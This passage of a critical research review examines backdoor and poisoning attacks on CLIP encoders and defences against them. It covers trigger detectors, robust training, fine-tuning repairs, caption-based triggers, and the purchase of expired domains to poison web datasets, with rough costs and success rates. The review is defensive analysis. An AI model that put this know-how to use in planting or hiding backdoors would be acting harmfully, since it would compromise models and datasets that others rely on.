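BackdoorIDS caught far more triggered images than the others, but it flagged more than a quarter of the clean ones. For every 1,000 images in the ResNet-50 test, 50 of them triggered, it would catch about 47 of the triggered images and wrongly flag about 270 clean ones. If refused clean images count as errors, clean accuracy fell from 57.48% to 42.49%, a drop few services could accept.

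The settings may be partly responsible for the false alarms. Huang, Li and colleagues found that basing the radius on more than five embeddings could bring false alarms close to zero, with only a slight drop in detection. They don't explain why they kept five as the default.

BackdoorIDS took about 0.2 seconds per image on one consumer graphics card, and DeDe took about 0.1 seconds once its decoder was trained. On the ViT-B/32 model, BackdoorIDS kept working under lighter JPEG compression but failed when the quality setting fell below 40.

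The study also covered BadEncoder, the related attack Drupe, and BadVision, which spreads a faint trigger over the whole image and targets the CLIP encoder inside LLaVA. BackdoorIDS caught 97% of the BadVision images, so it isn't limited to small patches, but it also flagged 23.78% of the clean images. DeDe caught only 7% of the BadVision images.

### Finding the trigger and painting over it

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also mask parts of the image, but their defence, CLIPGuard, tries to repair the image instead of rejecting it. It covers one grid cell at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. In the cells with the largest effect, a segmentation model outlines separate regions. CLIPGuard fills in each region s with plausible background and calculates a score:

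$$\text{Score}(s) = \alpha\,\Delta e_s + \beta\,\Delta\text{Sim}_s$$

The first term is the change in the image's embedding, and the second is the average drop in similarity to the captions that matched best before the repair. α and β weight the two terms. CLIPGuard keeps the repair if the score is above a threshold.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy say the defender needs no clean data. But the threshold for picking out sensitive cells depends on the dataset, and a defender would probably need some clean images to choose it.

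The tests covered seven kinds of attack, including BadNets, Blended, TrojVQA, printed triggers and BadCLIP. One of the seven, writing misleading words in the image, needs no backdoor. The tests measured the ASR and clean accuracy after repair, so there are no detection or false alarm rates to compare with the other methods. For BadCLIP, the ASR fell from 98.23% to 3.34% on STL-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, and clean accuracy fell from 88.60% to 81.67%. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the ASR fell from 98.80% to 2.13% and clean accuracy from 58.60% to 55.34%.

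The ImageNet figures look doubtful. A CLIP model should classify far more than 58.60% of images correctly when choosing among only ten easily distinguished classes. That accuracy and the ASR of 98.80% almost exactly match Liang and colleagues' 2024 results for a different encoder on all 1,000 classes. If Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy took their undefended figures from those results, the before-and-after comparison isn't valid.

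The ASR for Blended fell to about 6% on both collections. This is also surprising, because Blended's faint pattern covers the whole image and repairing a few regions should leave most of it in place.

With an 8-by-8 grid, CLIPGuard took 0.16 seconds to repair each image on STL-10 and 0.95 seconds on the ImageNet subset, where it uses a slower image generator to fill the gaps. Segmenting the whole image worked no better and took 3 and 8 seconds, respectively.

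### Comparing the encoder with trusted ones

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The Platonic Defense*, compare the suspect encoder with one or more trusted encoders, such as DINOv2, which was trained on images alone. They give every encoder the same image and change neither the image nor the text. Large models trained separately tend to agree on which images are similar, so disagreement is evidence of a backdoor. For example, the suspect encoder might represent a patched ship photo as a banana while the trusted ones represent it as a ship.

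The embeddings can't be compared directly because each encoder has its own coordinates and often a different number of dimensions. The defender therefore trains a small network on clean images to produce a score, called the energy, that is low when all the embeddings come from one image and high when the suspect encoder's embedding comes from a different image. Training requires no labels or poisoned examples. A second version of the network can repair a suspicious embedding by making it more consistent with those from the trusted encoders.

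Chen, Dong and colleagues prove that, for an ideal energy function, the average gap between mismatched and matched embeddings is at least their mutual information. This is a measure of how much the suspect encoder's embedding reveals about the trusted ones. If the gap is γ and a constant κ limits how widely the energies spread, then

$$\text{AUC} \ge 1 - 2e^{-\gamma^2/8\kappa^2}$$

A gap of 4κ guarantees an AUC of only 73%, while a gap of 8κ guarantees more than 99.9%.

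The guarantee covers embeddings from the wrong image, not all triggered images. A patched ship photo with a banana-like embedding is close to that case, so the method is promising against BadCLIP. Moving triggered photos closer to real bananas in the suspect encoder increases its disagreement with a trusted encoder. However, OpenAI's clean model already gives BadCLIP's patch a banana-like embedding, so it might partly agree with the poisoned model. DINOv2 would probably be a safer trusted encoder.

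Chen, Dong and colleagues tested the method on more than ten attacks against image-only and image-text encoders, and reported large gains over earlier defences. Each check requires running every trusted encoder as well as the suspect one. A defender could use a trusted encoder instead of the suspect one, so the method is most useful when the suspect model does something the trusted ones can't.

### Five detectors against BadCLIP++

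Liang and colleagues tested STRIP, SCALE-UP, TeCo, BDetCLIP and DeDe against the BadCLIP++ attack and concluded that the attack reduces all five to nearly random guessing. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged images that contain the trigger, and recall is the share of images with the trigger that are flagged. The AUPR is the average precision across all levels of recall. Because 30% of the test images contained the trigger, random guessing gives an AUPR of about 30%.

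| Detector | BadNets | Blended | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 36.73% | 20.98% | 52.38% | 19.85% |
| SCALE-UP | 50.55% | 45.13% | 45.86% | 28.26% |
| TeCo | 41.74% | 86.76% | 31.08% | 29.67% |
| BDetCLIP | 18.01% | 17.82% | 17.62% | 17.41% |
| DeDe | 81.28% | 27.75% | 75.20% | 26.20% |

Liang and colleagues write that a lower AUPR means better detection, but normally a higher one does. The normal reading fits the table better because it agrees with the results of Niu and colleagues, who found that TeCo detected Blended well, with an AUC of 95.4%, and that STRIP ranked Blended images the wrong way round. In the table, TeCo's AUPR for Blended is 86.76% and STRIP's is well below 30%.

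On that reading, SCALE-UP and TeCo did about as badly as guessing against BadCLIP++. DeDe did slightly worse, although it had detected BadCLIP fairly well.

STRIP's AUPR against BadCLIP++ was 19.85%. With 30% of the images triggered, random guessing would score about 30%, and the lowest possible score is about 16.8%, which a detector gets by ranking every triggered image below every clean one. A defender who used STRIP as designed would have missed nearly all the triggered images, but one who flagged the other end of its ranking would probably have caught most of them. The data filter PSBD had the same problem with this attack.

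BDetCLIP's figures are even closer to the lowest possible value, for every attack in the table. BDetCLIP treats low scores as suspicious, and Liang and colleagues may have ranked high scores as suspicious by mistake. In that case, BDetCLIP detected every attack almost perfectly, but that would conflict with Niu and colleagues' AUC of 69.4% for BadCLIP. Another possibility is that only 17% or 18% of the images in the BDetCLIP runs contained a trigger, in which case all its figures are no better than guessing. Liang and colleagues also describe AUC curves close to the diagonal for BadCLIP++, which fits the second explanation better, although they give the share of triggered images as 30%.

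BDetCLIP and DeDe are the only newer screening methods with published results on BadCLIP++, and both sets of results come from the attack's developers. Huang, Li and colleagues tested BackdoorIDS on BadCLIP but not on its successor, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy did the same with CLIPGuard. There appear to be no results on BadCLIP++ for Subspace Detection or the Platonic Defense.

BackdoorIDS may have a fair chance of detecting BadCLIP++ images. The PSBD test suggested that small disturbances hardly change the model's predictions for these images, and BackdoorIDS checks for that kind of stability in its first few masked copies. The trigger is also a small block that masking can cover. The blended captions, which helped BadCLIP++ get past filters on the training data, make no difference during use because the incoming image has no caption.

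## Tests of training and fine-tuning methods that suppress backdoors

A defender who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. A backdoor depends on a link between its trigger and target that the rest of the data doesn't support. A training method that weakens such links should therefore weaken the backdoor, whatever the trigger and target are. It also weakens some genuine links, which lowers clean accuracy. Because the defender doesn't know the trigger, they can't measure the attack success rate and have to rely on experiments with known backdoors.

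### Giving images new captions

*Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, by Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman, presents RoCLIP, a method for developers who have to train on data they don't trust. The developer keeps a pool of recent captions, about 2% of the size of the dataset. In every third pass through the data, the developer pairs each image with the most similar caption in the pool instead of its own.

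A dog photo will usually get another caption about dogs, so little information is lost. A patched ship photo with a banana caption will probably get a caption about boats, provided the model hasn't learned the backdoor yet. RoCLIP relies on the model learning clean pairs faster than poisoned ones, because many similar clean pairs push the weights in the same direction. The developer also crops, flips, blurs and recolours the images, and deletes, swaps or replaces words in the captions.

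In a test with 1 million image-caption pairs, 150 of which had a photo with the trigger patch, RoCLIP lowered the attack success rate from 78% to 0%. Targeted poisoning succeeded for 2 of 16 photos with RoCLIP, compared with 15 of 16 with ordinary CLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell by nearly a third, from 9.6% to 6.6%, although the paper describes RoCLIP's zero-shot accuracy as similar to that of ordinary CLIP. Linear-probe accuracy rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

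A smaller experiment, with 100,000 pairs, separated the effect of the pool from that of the altered images and captions:

| Training method | Backdoor ASR | Targeted poisoning | Linear-probe accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 42.3% | 75% | 62.1% |
| Caption pool only | 0.67% | 0% | 60.1% |
| Altered images and captions only | 0.33% | 12.5% | 72.9% |
| Both | 0% | 0% | 67.1% |

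The pool, which is new in RoCLIP, was hardly needed against the patch. Altering the images and captions alone worked just as well and gave better accuracy. The patch always sat in the top left corner, where random cropping often cuts it off, so a patch in random positions would be a harder test. The pool helped more against targeted poisoning.

To defend against heavier targeted poisoning, the researchers re-matched the captions in every second pass through the training data. With 1% of the data poisoned, only 12.5% of the attacks succeeded, but zero-shot accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 21.3%, compared with 34.9% for ordinary CLIP.

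### Sorting pairs into safe and risky

The same three researchers later developed SafeCLIP, which tries to keep poisoned pairs away from the CLIP loss altogether. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2024), in *Better Safe than Sorry*, describe four steps:

1. For five passes, the developer trains the image encoder on images alone and the text encoder on captions alone. A patched ship photo should settle near other ships and its caption near other banana captions, with nothing pulling the two together.
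2. The developer makes one pass with the CLIP loss at about a hundredth of the usual learning rate. Ship photos as a group move slightly toward ship captions, and the poisoned pair stays far apart.
3. The developer fits two overlapping bell curves to the similarities of all the pairs. A pair counts as safe if it belongs to the higher curve with a probability above 90%.
4. Training continues with the CLIP loss on the safe pairs only. The risky images and captions still train their own encoders separately. After each pass, the developer scores the pairs again and enlarges the safe set by 1% of the data.

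SafeCLIP can start with a very strict threshold, unlike a filter that deletes suspicious pairs, because clean pairs can join the safe set later. In a test with 1 million pairs, 0.05% of them poisoned, the first safe set held about 11% of the data. Poisoned pairs made up 0.000375% of that set, or less than one pair.

On the full 3 million pairs of Conceptual Captions, the patch attack had a success rate of 100% with ordinary training and 0% with either RoCLIP or SafeCLIP. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 19.4% for ordinary CLIP, 18.2% for SafeCLIP and only 5.8% for RoCLIP. Averaged over ten image collections, accuracy was 0.9 points higher with SafeCLIP than with ordinary CLIP, and 9.7 points lower with RoCLIP.

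The comparison somewhat disadvantages RoCLIP, which got 24 passes while the others got 48. But Yang and colleagues stopped it early because longer training lets the attacks succeed more often, so the short training is partly due to a limitation of the method. In a longer run of 64 passes on 1 million pairs, SafeCLIP's ASR was still 0% at the end, when 80% of the data was in the safe set. A pass with SafeCLIP takes only about a tenth longer than an ordinary one.

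The SafeCLIP paper also tested an attack that used patched images with correct captions to target the image-only training. SafeCLIP put 94.5% of those images in the risky set, and the attack success rate under a linear probe was 0%.

### CleanCLIP's two losses

Someone who downloads a finished model can't use either method, but can fine-tune the model on clean pairs. Bansal and colleagues do this in *CleanCLIP* with the sum of two losses:

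$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}}$$

The first is the usual CLIP loss, and the weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> are both 1 by default. The second is a self-supervised loss, which compares each image I<sub>j</sub> with an altered copy of itself, Ĩ<sub>j</sub>, and each caption T<sub>j</sub> with an altered copy T̃<sub>j</sub>:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SS}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle I_j,\tilde I_k\rangle/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_j\rangle/\tau}}{\sum_{k} e^{\langle T_j,\tilde T_k\rangle/\tau}}\right]$$

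The symbols here stand for embeddings. The loss is low when an image is much closer to its own altered copy than to the altered copies of other images, and likewise for captions. The image encoder therefore has to represent what a picture shows without using the captions.

Bansal and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on 3 million pairs, 1,500 of them poisoned, then fine-tuned it on 100,000 clean pairs. These are the results for the patch attack:

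| Fine-tuning | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.06% | 99.94% |
| CLIP loss only | 18.49% | 99.80% |
| Self-supervised loss only | 13.05% | 0.90% |
| Both losses | 18.10% | 10.46% |

The clean pairs don't contain the patch, so the CLIP loss alone does little to change the model's response to it. The self-supervised loss rearranges the embeddings enough to break the backdoor, but it also damages the match between images and captions. Using both losses preserves most of that match. In a model with a Blended backdoor, the similarity between a photo and its triggered copy was only 0.19. After CleanCLIP it was about 0.72, close to the 0.80 in a model trained without poisoned data.

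The amount of clean data affects how well the defense works against patch attacks. With 10,000 clean pairs instead of 100,000, the patch attack still had an ASR of 53%, while Blended fell to 5.9%. Backdoors were easier to remove when fewer pairs were poisoned. With 75 of the 3 million pairs poisoned, a version of CleanCLIP with a stronger self-supervised loss lowered the ASR from 95.26% to 2.38%. With 1,500 poisoned pairs, the ASR after this defense was 7.7%.

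The backdoor learned from scratch also succeeded against a linear probe 89.81% of the time, which CleanCLIP reduced to 3.73%. The simple patches that Liang and colleagues added to OpenAI's model succeeded against a linear probe far less often. When Bansal and colleagues added a patch backdoor to OpenAI's model, fine-tuning on 250,000 clean pairs lowered the attack success rate from 94.6% to 17% and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

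A user who only needs a classifier with fixed labels can take the simpler option of fine-tuning the image encoder on labelled images. Using 5,000 labelled ImageNet images brought the ASR to 0% for all four attacks in the study, but accuracy was only about 13%. Reaching 41% accuracy took 50,000 images. The classifier also can't match images with arbitrary captions as CLIP does.

CleanCLIP's losses are much less effective during the original training, when the poisoned pairs are still in the data. The patch attack then had an ASR of 90.72%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the self-supervised loss clusters the patched images, which makes it even easier for the CLIP loss to associate them with banana captions.

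Adding a self-supervised loss to CLIP's contrastive loss during pre-training may make a backdoor harder to remove afterwards. Verma and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Backdoor Mitigation Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, found that CleanCLIP's success depends on the loss used in pre-training. A model that learned a backdoor under both losses has presumably learned one that satisfies both, so fine-tuning with the same losses has less to correct. Developers sometimes add self-supervised losses because they improve accuracy.

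### Poison in the captions

ToxicTextCLIP, by Yao and colleagues, attacks CLIP through the wording of captions. One version is targeted poisoning, and the other is a backdoor that responds to trigger words in a text query.

For targeted poisoning, existing captions about the wrong label often mention other things that weaken the association. To use two made-up captions as an example, an attacker would prefer "a banana in a bowl with apples" to "a banana on the bonnet of a car", because without the word "banana" the first still suggests fruit, while the second suggests a car.

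To do this automatically, the attacker deletes up to a set number of words from a caption in every possible combination. The best description of the background is the shortened caption S with the highest value of

$$\text{sim}(S,\ \text{the caption's image}) - \text{sim}(S,\ \text{the target class})$$

The class embedding is an average over many standard phrases about the class. The attacker then ranks the full captions by how similar their backgrounds are to the class. The background has to suit the target class rather than the photo under attack.

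The attacker may not find enough good captions. In a collection of 1 million, more than half of ImageNet's classes had fewer than the 30 an attack needs. To create more, the attacker adds a fraction of an image's embedding to the embedding of its caption and has a text generator turn the result into new captions. After discarding those that share too many words, the attacker can repeat both steps with the new captions.

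The full method fooled the model on 23 of 24 photos (the 95.83% reported in the abstract). Without the selection step or the rewriting step, it fooled the model on 20 or 21, so the benefit of each step is uncertain with so few photos.

To plant the backdoor, the attacker pairs ordinary photos of boats with captions about other things and adds a trigger to each caption. The trigger is either the rare word "zx" or the sentence "Please return high-quality results." With the sentence as the trigger, a boat was the top search result 98.68% of the time (Hit@1), compared with 0.38% without an attack.

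The next table gives the results after each defence, for models trained from scratch on 1 million pairs from Conceptual Captions:

| Attack | Measure | No defence | RoCLIP | SafeCLIP | CleanCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted poisoning | Success | 95.83% | 70.83% | 64.17% | 75.00% |
| Word trigger | Hit@1 | 92.66% | 48.21% | 29.72% | 90.66% |
| Sentence trigger | Hit@1 | 98.68% | 91.15% | 60.96% | 86.63% |

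Yao and colleagues say their attack bypasses all three defences. The claim is fair for the sentence trigger under RoCLIP and both triggers under CleanCLIP, but SafeCLIP cut the word trigger's success by more than two-thirds.

The way each defence treats text probably explains part of the pattern. RoCLIP and SafeCLIP randomly delete, swap and replace words while training on the poisoned captions, which can easily remove "zx" but rarely a whole sentence. CleanCLIP alters words only in clean captions, which are unlikely to contain "zx", so fine-tuning barely changes what the model has learned about that word. Cropping and blurring the images can't help against either trigger because both are in the text.

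It is less clear why targeted poisoning survived so well, since its captions don't match the photo. Even against an older attack, RoCLIP did worse here than in its developers' own test. That attack succeeded for a third of the photos here. The victim model was trained for only 10 passes over the data, so RoCLIP may have re-matched the captions just three times.

A filter for badly written captions wouldn't help much either. The generated captions had a lower perplexity (409) than the original web captions (755), meaning that a language model could predict their text more easily. Yao and colleagues suggest checking instead whether each thing a caption mentions is visible in the image.

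### Backdoors designed to survive repair

Liang and colleagues tested how well BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ survive these and other defences in OpenAI's ResNet-50 model. The table gives the ASR after each defence, and its last column gives clean accuracy for the BadCLIP++ model.

| Defence | BadNets | BadCLIP | BadCLIP++ | Clean accuracy, BadCLIP++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.00% | 98.81% | 99.99% | 58.92% |
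| Ordinary clean fine-tuning | 64.52% | 92.50% | 99.99% | 54.12% |
| CleanCLIP | 17.13% | 89.60% | 99.98% | 54.45% |
| CleanerCLIP | 38.77% | 1.61% | 96.32% | 53.22% |
| TSC | 93.89% | 96.57% | 99.99% | 55.51% |
| RoCLIP | 91.06% | 90.13% | 97.05% | 57.03% |
| UBT | 0.00% | 0.02% | 98.67% | 57.20% |
| SafeCLIP | 0.11% | 0.12% | 0.37% | 15.21% |

CleanerCLIP extends CleanCLIP with captions in which specific details have been changed. Siyuan Liang, the lead developer of BadCLIP, helped create it. TSC adds symmetry constraints to fine-tuning, and UBT makes the model unlearn suspicious pairs. The fine-tuning methods also lower an unpoisoned model's accuracy by 3 to 4 points, so most of the accuracy loss in those rows comes from the fine-tuning itself.

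CleanerCLIP reduced BadCLIP's ASR to 1.61% in one test but was less effective in a later one. In *InverTune*, Sun, Li and colleagues measured an ASR of 21.16% after CleanerCLIP with "mushroom" as the target and 20.41% with "banana", so the choice of target doesn't explain the higher ASR. On the transformer-based ViT-B/32 model, the ASR was 64.60%.

Liang and colleagues tested BadCLIP++ against eight defences that change how the model learns. Its ASR stayed above 99.90% under four of them: ordinary fine-tuning, CleanCLIP, TSC and ABL. CleanerCLIP left the ASR at 96.32%, which is still a very effective backdoor, but SafeCLIP removed the backdoor almost completely. These results contradict the paper's abstract, which says that BadCLIP++ keeps an ASR above 99.90% under nineteen defences. The other eleven defences are detectors or filters, which Liang and colleagues judged by detection measures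 instead of the ASR.

They dismiss SafeCLIP because a clean accuracy of 15.21% makes the model almost unusable. But its accuracy was only 20.94% even without poisoned data, and Yang and colleagues got 19.4% from ordinary CLIP trained from scratch on 3 million pairs. The low accuracy may therefore come much more from training a new model on little data than from SafeCLIP itself. Alternatively, SafeCLIP's first steps may have damaged OpenAI's trained model. Training an undefended model in the same way would show which explanation is right.

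RoCLIP probably fails because it has to re-match the captions before the model learns the backdoor, and a trained model probably learns a patch very quickly. With BadCLIP, OpenAI's model already represents the patched photo as similar to a banana, so the closest caption in the pool may well be about bananas.

The figures for BadCLIP++ in the table are for an attacker who controls the training. With poisoned data alone, its ASR was 93.41% after ordinary fine-tuning and 81.13% after CleanCLIP, which is lower than BadCLIP's 89.60% after CleanCLIP. Adding the loss term that ties each poisoned image to its blended caption raised the ASR after CleanCLIP to 99.98%. The theoretical limit on forgetting also relies on the extra loss terms, so neither it nor the results in the table are strong evidence about a victim who trains on poisoned web data.

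### Recovering a trigger to guide the repair

Sun and colleagues presented InverTune at the NDSS security conference in February 2026. It first tries to work out what the backdoor does, then repairs the model. It doesn't need the poisoned data or any prior knowledge of the target.

The defender first computes a universal adversarial perturbation, a single pattern that makes the model misclassify as many images as possible. In a backdoored model, the easiest way to cause these errors tends to be through the backdoor. The defender compares how often the model predicts each label with and without the pattern, and takes the label with the largest increase as the backdoor's target. In a model whose target was "mushroom", the frequency of that prediction rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom.

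Sun and colleagues also offer a proof that the pattern leads to the target, but the proof assumes that the backdoor is the most efficient way to shift an image's embedding toward any caption. This assumption is close to the conclusion itself, so the experiments are better evidence.

Next, the defender searches for a small pattern that makes the model classify images as the suspected target while changing their appearance and embeddings as little as possible. The pattern doesn't have to match the real trigger. For BadCLIP, the recovered pattern had an ASR of 89.72%, compared with 98.36% for the real trigger.

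The defender then runs clean images through the model with and without the recovered trigger, and finds the layers and neurons that react most to it. Fine-tuning changes only those neurons. One loss term makes their activity the same with and without the trigger, and another keeps the similarities between clean images and captions as they were. The first two stages use 50,000 ImageNet images, but fine-tuning needs only 64 images and 200 training steps.

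InverTune lowered BadCLIP's ASR from 98.36% to 0.49% and clean accuracy from 58.32% to 55.25%. On ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, it brought the ASR below 0.2%, but accuracy fell by 6 to 7 points. Recovering the trigger was essential, since BadCLIP kept an ASR of 54.33% when Sun and colleagues used the first pattern instead.

The repair also depends on identifying the target, or something very close to it:

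| Label used for the repair | BadCLIP's ASR afterwards |
|---|---|
| Mushroom (the real target) | 0.49% |
| Agaric | 0.97% |
| Maillot | 49.38% |
| Bee | 78.88% |

The defender chooses from the 1,000 ImageNet labels. Sun and colleagues argue that if the target is not on the list, a closely related label usually will be, such as "agaric" for "mushroom". This is plausible for everyday objects but less so for a brand, a person or a political slogan.

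They also tested two attacks in which the attacker knows the method and trains the trigger to resist recovery. In the stronger one, the recovered trigger worked only 63.51% of the time, but the repair still reduced the ASR to 0.01%, so it evidently doesn't need an exact copy of the trigger.

InverTune's main comparison covers six attacks, including BadCLIP but not BadCLIP++. InverTune might work better than CleanCLIP against BadCLIP++, because BadCLIP++ is designed to resist fine-tuning on clean data, while InverTune trains directly on images with a recovered trigger. But InverTune would first have to find the target, and the scanner SEER, which also searches for a target and a trigger, flagged BadCLIP++ only 20% of the time.

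Hossain, Sajeeda and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, also look for the backdoor before fine-tuning. Their method, EftCLIP, compares the objects the suspect CLIP model recognises in an image with those a separate segmentation model finds. If CLIP detects an umbrella and the segmentation model doesn't, "umbrella" may be the attacker's target. The defender collects the labels of the affected images, builds a clean fine-tuning set in which those labels appear more often, and then fine-tunes the model as in CleanCLIP.

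In tests with 500 and 1,000 triggered images, EftCLIP detected between 87.4% and 90.1%. Those rates are hard to judge without the share of clean images it flags by mistake. The fine-tuning set that Hossain and colleagues describe as compact is the same size as in the CleanCLIP experiments, with 100,000 pairs for the model trained on 3 million and 250,000 for the one trained on 400 million.

The tests used patch triggers and WaNet's image warping, but not BadCLIP or BadCLIP++. If one of those two attacks makes CLIP classify a ship as a banana, a segmentation model trained without the poisoned data should still label the ship differently, so it may be possible to find the affected images. The repair is more doubtful, because CleanCLIP's fine-tuning left the BadCLIP and BadCLIP++ backdoors largely intact.

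## Evidence from real datasets and released models

In almost every experiment described so far, the researchers poisoned the training data themselves. A real attacker would first have to get poisoned pairs into a dataset that other people use, or persuade people to download a poisoned model.

### Buying part of a dataset

Curators of large image-text datasets usually publish links instead of images, so each user must download the images, sometimes years later. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) describes this arrangement for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs for training models like CLIP.

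The downloaded images may differ from what the curators saw. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* describes split-view poisoning, an attack that exploits this difference. The attacker buys expired domain names and so controls every image that the dataset links to on those domains. The dataset's captions stay the same.

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues measured how much of ten datasets an attacker could take over in this way. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then calculated how many images an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the domains with the most images per dollar. The table gives the results for five of the datasets.

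| Dataset | Pairs | Released | Images on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 2018 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 2021 | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | not given |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 2021 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 2022 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
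| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 2022 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

Older datasets tend to have more expired domains, but new ones are also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released during the study, and on that day the $1,000 budget was already enough to buy domains hosting 0.1% of its images. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some domains had expired during that time.

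At July 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M. In LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

However, an attacker who wants to choose the backdoor's target would need to spend more than $60. The cheapest domains host images with captions on many subjects, so an attacker who wants "banana" as the target has to find cheap domains with enough banana captions. The domains for the simulated attack on LAION-400M would have cost at most $1,000 for ten labels, or about $100 per label. That is probably a better guide to the price of an attack, although the simulation used no trigger.

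The fixed captions also limit which attacks are possible. BadCLIP could work through expired domains, because its attacker puts patched photos under existing banana captions. BadCLIP++ is harder to deliver, because its attacker has to blend a phrase into each caption, which helps the attack get past filters but can't be done through expired domains. An attacker could control the captions too by publishing web pages before the curators collect their links, but the pages might not end up in the dataset.

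Expired domains are useful to an attacker only if people are still downloading the images. To check whether they are, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests, returning an error message instead of an image. They counted an IP address as downloading the dataset only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's links on those domains and those links made up at least half of its requests there. By this strict measure, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads in six months.

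The researchers also describe a way to poison Wikipedia, which publishes copies of its articles on a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit an article just before the copying program reaches it, so the edit stays in the published copy even if a volunteer soon reverses it. They estimated that this could work for 6.5% of English articles. The main risk is to language models, though some image datasets also link to many pictures from Wikipedia.

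### Checking for changed images

A curator can protect a list of links by adding a cryptographic hash for each image, which is a short code calculated from the file that changes if even one pixel changes. The user's download program recalculates the hash and discards any image that doesn't match.

When Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues began their study, only two of the ten datasets had such hashes, both small collections of faces. After they warned the curators, six more datasets included hashes, among them Conceptual Captions, Conceptual 12M and LAION-400M. LAION (2024), the non-profit behind the LAION datasets, says it calculated hashes for all LAION-5B images in early 2023 in response to the study. CommonPool's curators included a hash for every image from the start, a measure that *DataComp* (2023) labels "Safeguard for data poisoning".

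Many users probably don't benefit, because the usual download program, *img2dataset*, doesn't compare each image's hash with the curator's unless they ask it to. By default, it only calculates the hash and saves it. The program accounted for about three-quarters of the requests in the domain experiment. Its documentation recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that it also removes some good images.

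Of the 3.3 million images in the original Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes, so requiring a match would discard 62% of the images still available. Most of the mismatched images had presumably changed for harmless reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. LAION-400M's curators made the hash check optional to avoid such losses.

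A perceptual hash stays the same after small changes to an image, so checking it would keep more of the data than checking a cryptographic hash. COYO-700M includes perceptual hashes, but an attacker can alter a poisoned image until its perceptual hash matches the original's. Neither kind of hash helps if the image was already poisoned when the curator downloaded it.

### The birthday cakes in Conceptual Captions

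The best-known possible backdoor in a real dataset appears to be accidental. When Huang and colleagues ran their outlier detector on Conceptual Captions without adding any poison, a group of near-identical birthday cake pictures ranked highly. The pictures appear 798 times, always with the caption "the birthday cake with candles in the form of a number icon". They make up about 0.03% of the data, roughly three times the poisoning rate at which the patch attack worked in the same researchers' experiments.

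There are 798 cake pictures, but each one usually looks isolated to the detector because the random batches it searches contain on average only 0.7 others.

A high score doesn't prove that the pictures are a backdoor, because the detector also flags placeholder images, as Huang, Erfani and colleagues note on the study's project page, *Detect CLIP Backdoor Samples*. A placeholder appears under many captions, like the photo in a targeted poisoning attack, but its captions have no subject in common.

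Huang and colleagues therefore used trigger inversion to search for a trigger pattern that would make a model match any photo to the cake caption. The pattern they recovered from their own model had an ASR of 92.38%. They then repeated the search on a ResNet-50 model trained on Conceptual 12M from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains and releases CLIP models. The pattern they recovered from this model had an ASR of 98.92%. They conclude that the cake pictures had created an unintended backdoor, and that a widely used public model contained it.

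The ASRs show that both models have a weakness that an attacker could exploit, but the cake pictures may not have caused it, because a search of this kind can also succeed on models trained without such pictures.

### What a clean model would do

In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) searched 56 ordinary models from public websites and found 315 patterns that worked like triggers, with at least one in every model. A patch of about 22 by 22 pixels, covering 0.9% of the image, caused a standard ImageNet classifier to give 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images the same label, slightly more than the 92.38% for the cake pattern in Huang and colleagues' own model.

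CLIP has similar weaknesses. *AdvCLIP* (2023) describes patches that work on many different images, and tests them on the encoders that OpenAI released, including ResNet-50. In later work, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, computed a single faint pattern that misleads many CLIP models at once. One version of their method takes any text the attacker chooses and adjusts the pattern to make images more similar to that text:

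$$\max_{\delta}\ \text{average over images } x \text{ of } \cos\big(f(x+\delta),\ g(t)\big)$$

Here δ is the pattern, t is the chosen text, and f and g are the image and text encoders. The pattern may change each pixel value by at most 12 on a scale of 255. The search for the cake trigger has much the same aim, with the cake caption as t. So the five researchers who reported the cake finding also developed a method that finds such patterns without any backdoor.

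Tao and colleagues call all such patterns natural backdoors, whatever caused them, and the cake trigger fits that definition. They also argue that natural backdoors come mainly from the make-up of the training data, so 798 copies of a picture could plausibly produce one. Huang and colleagues make a more specific claim, which needs a comparison with models or captions that the cake pictures didn't affect. They don't appear to have made that comparison.

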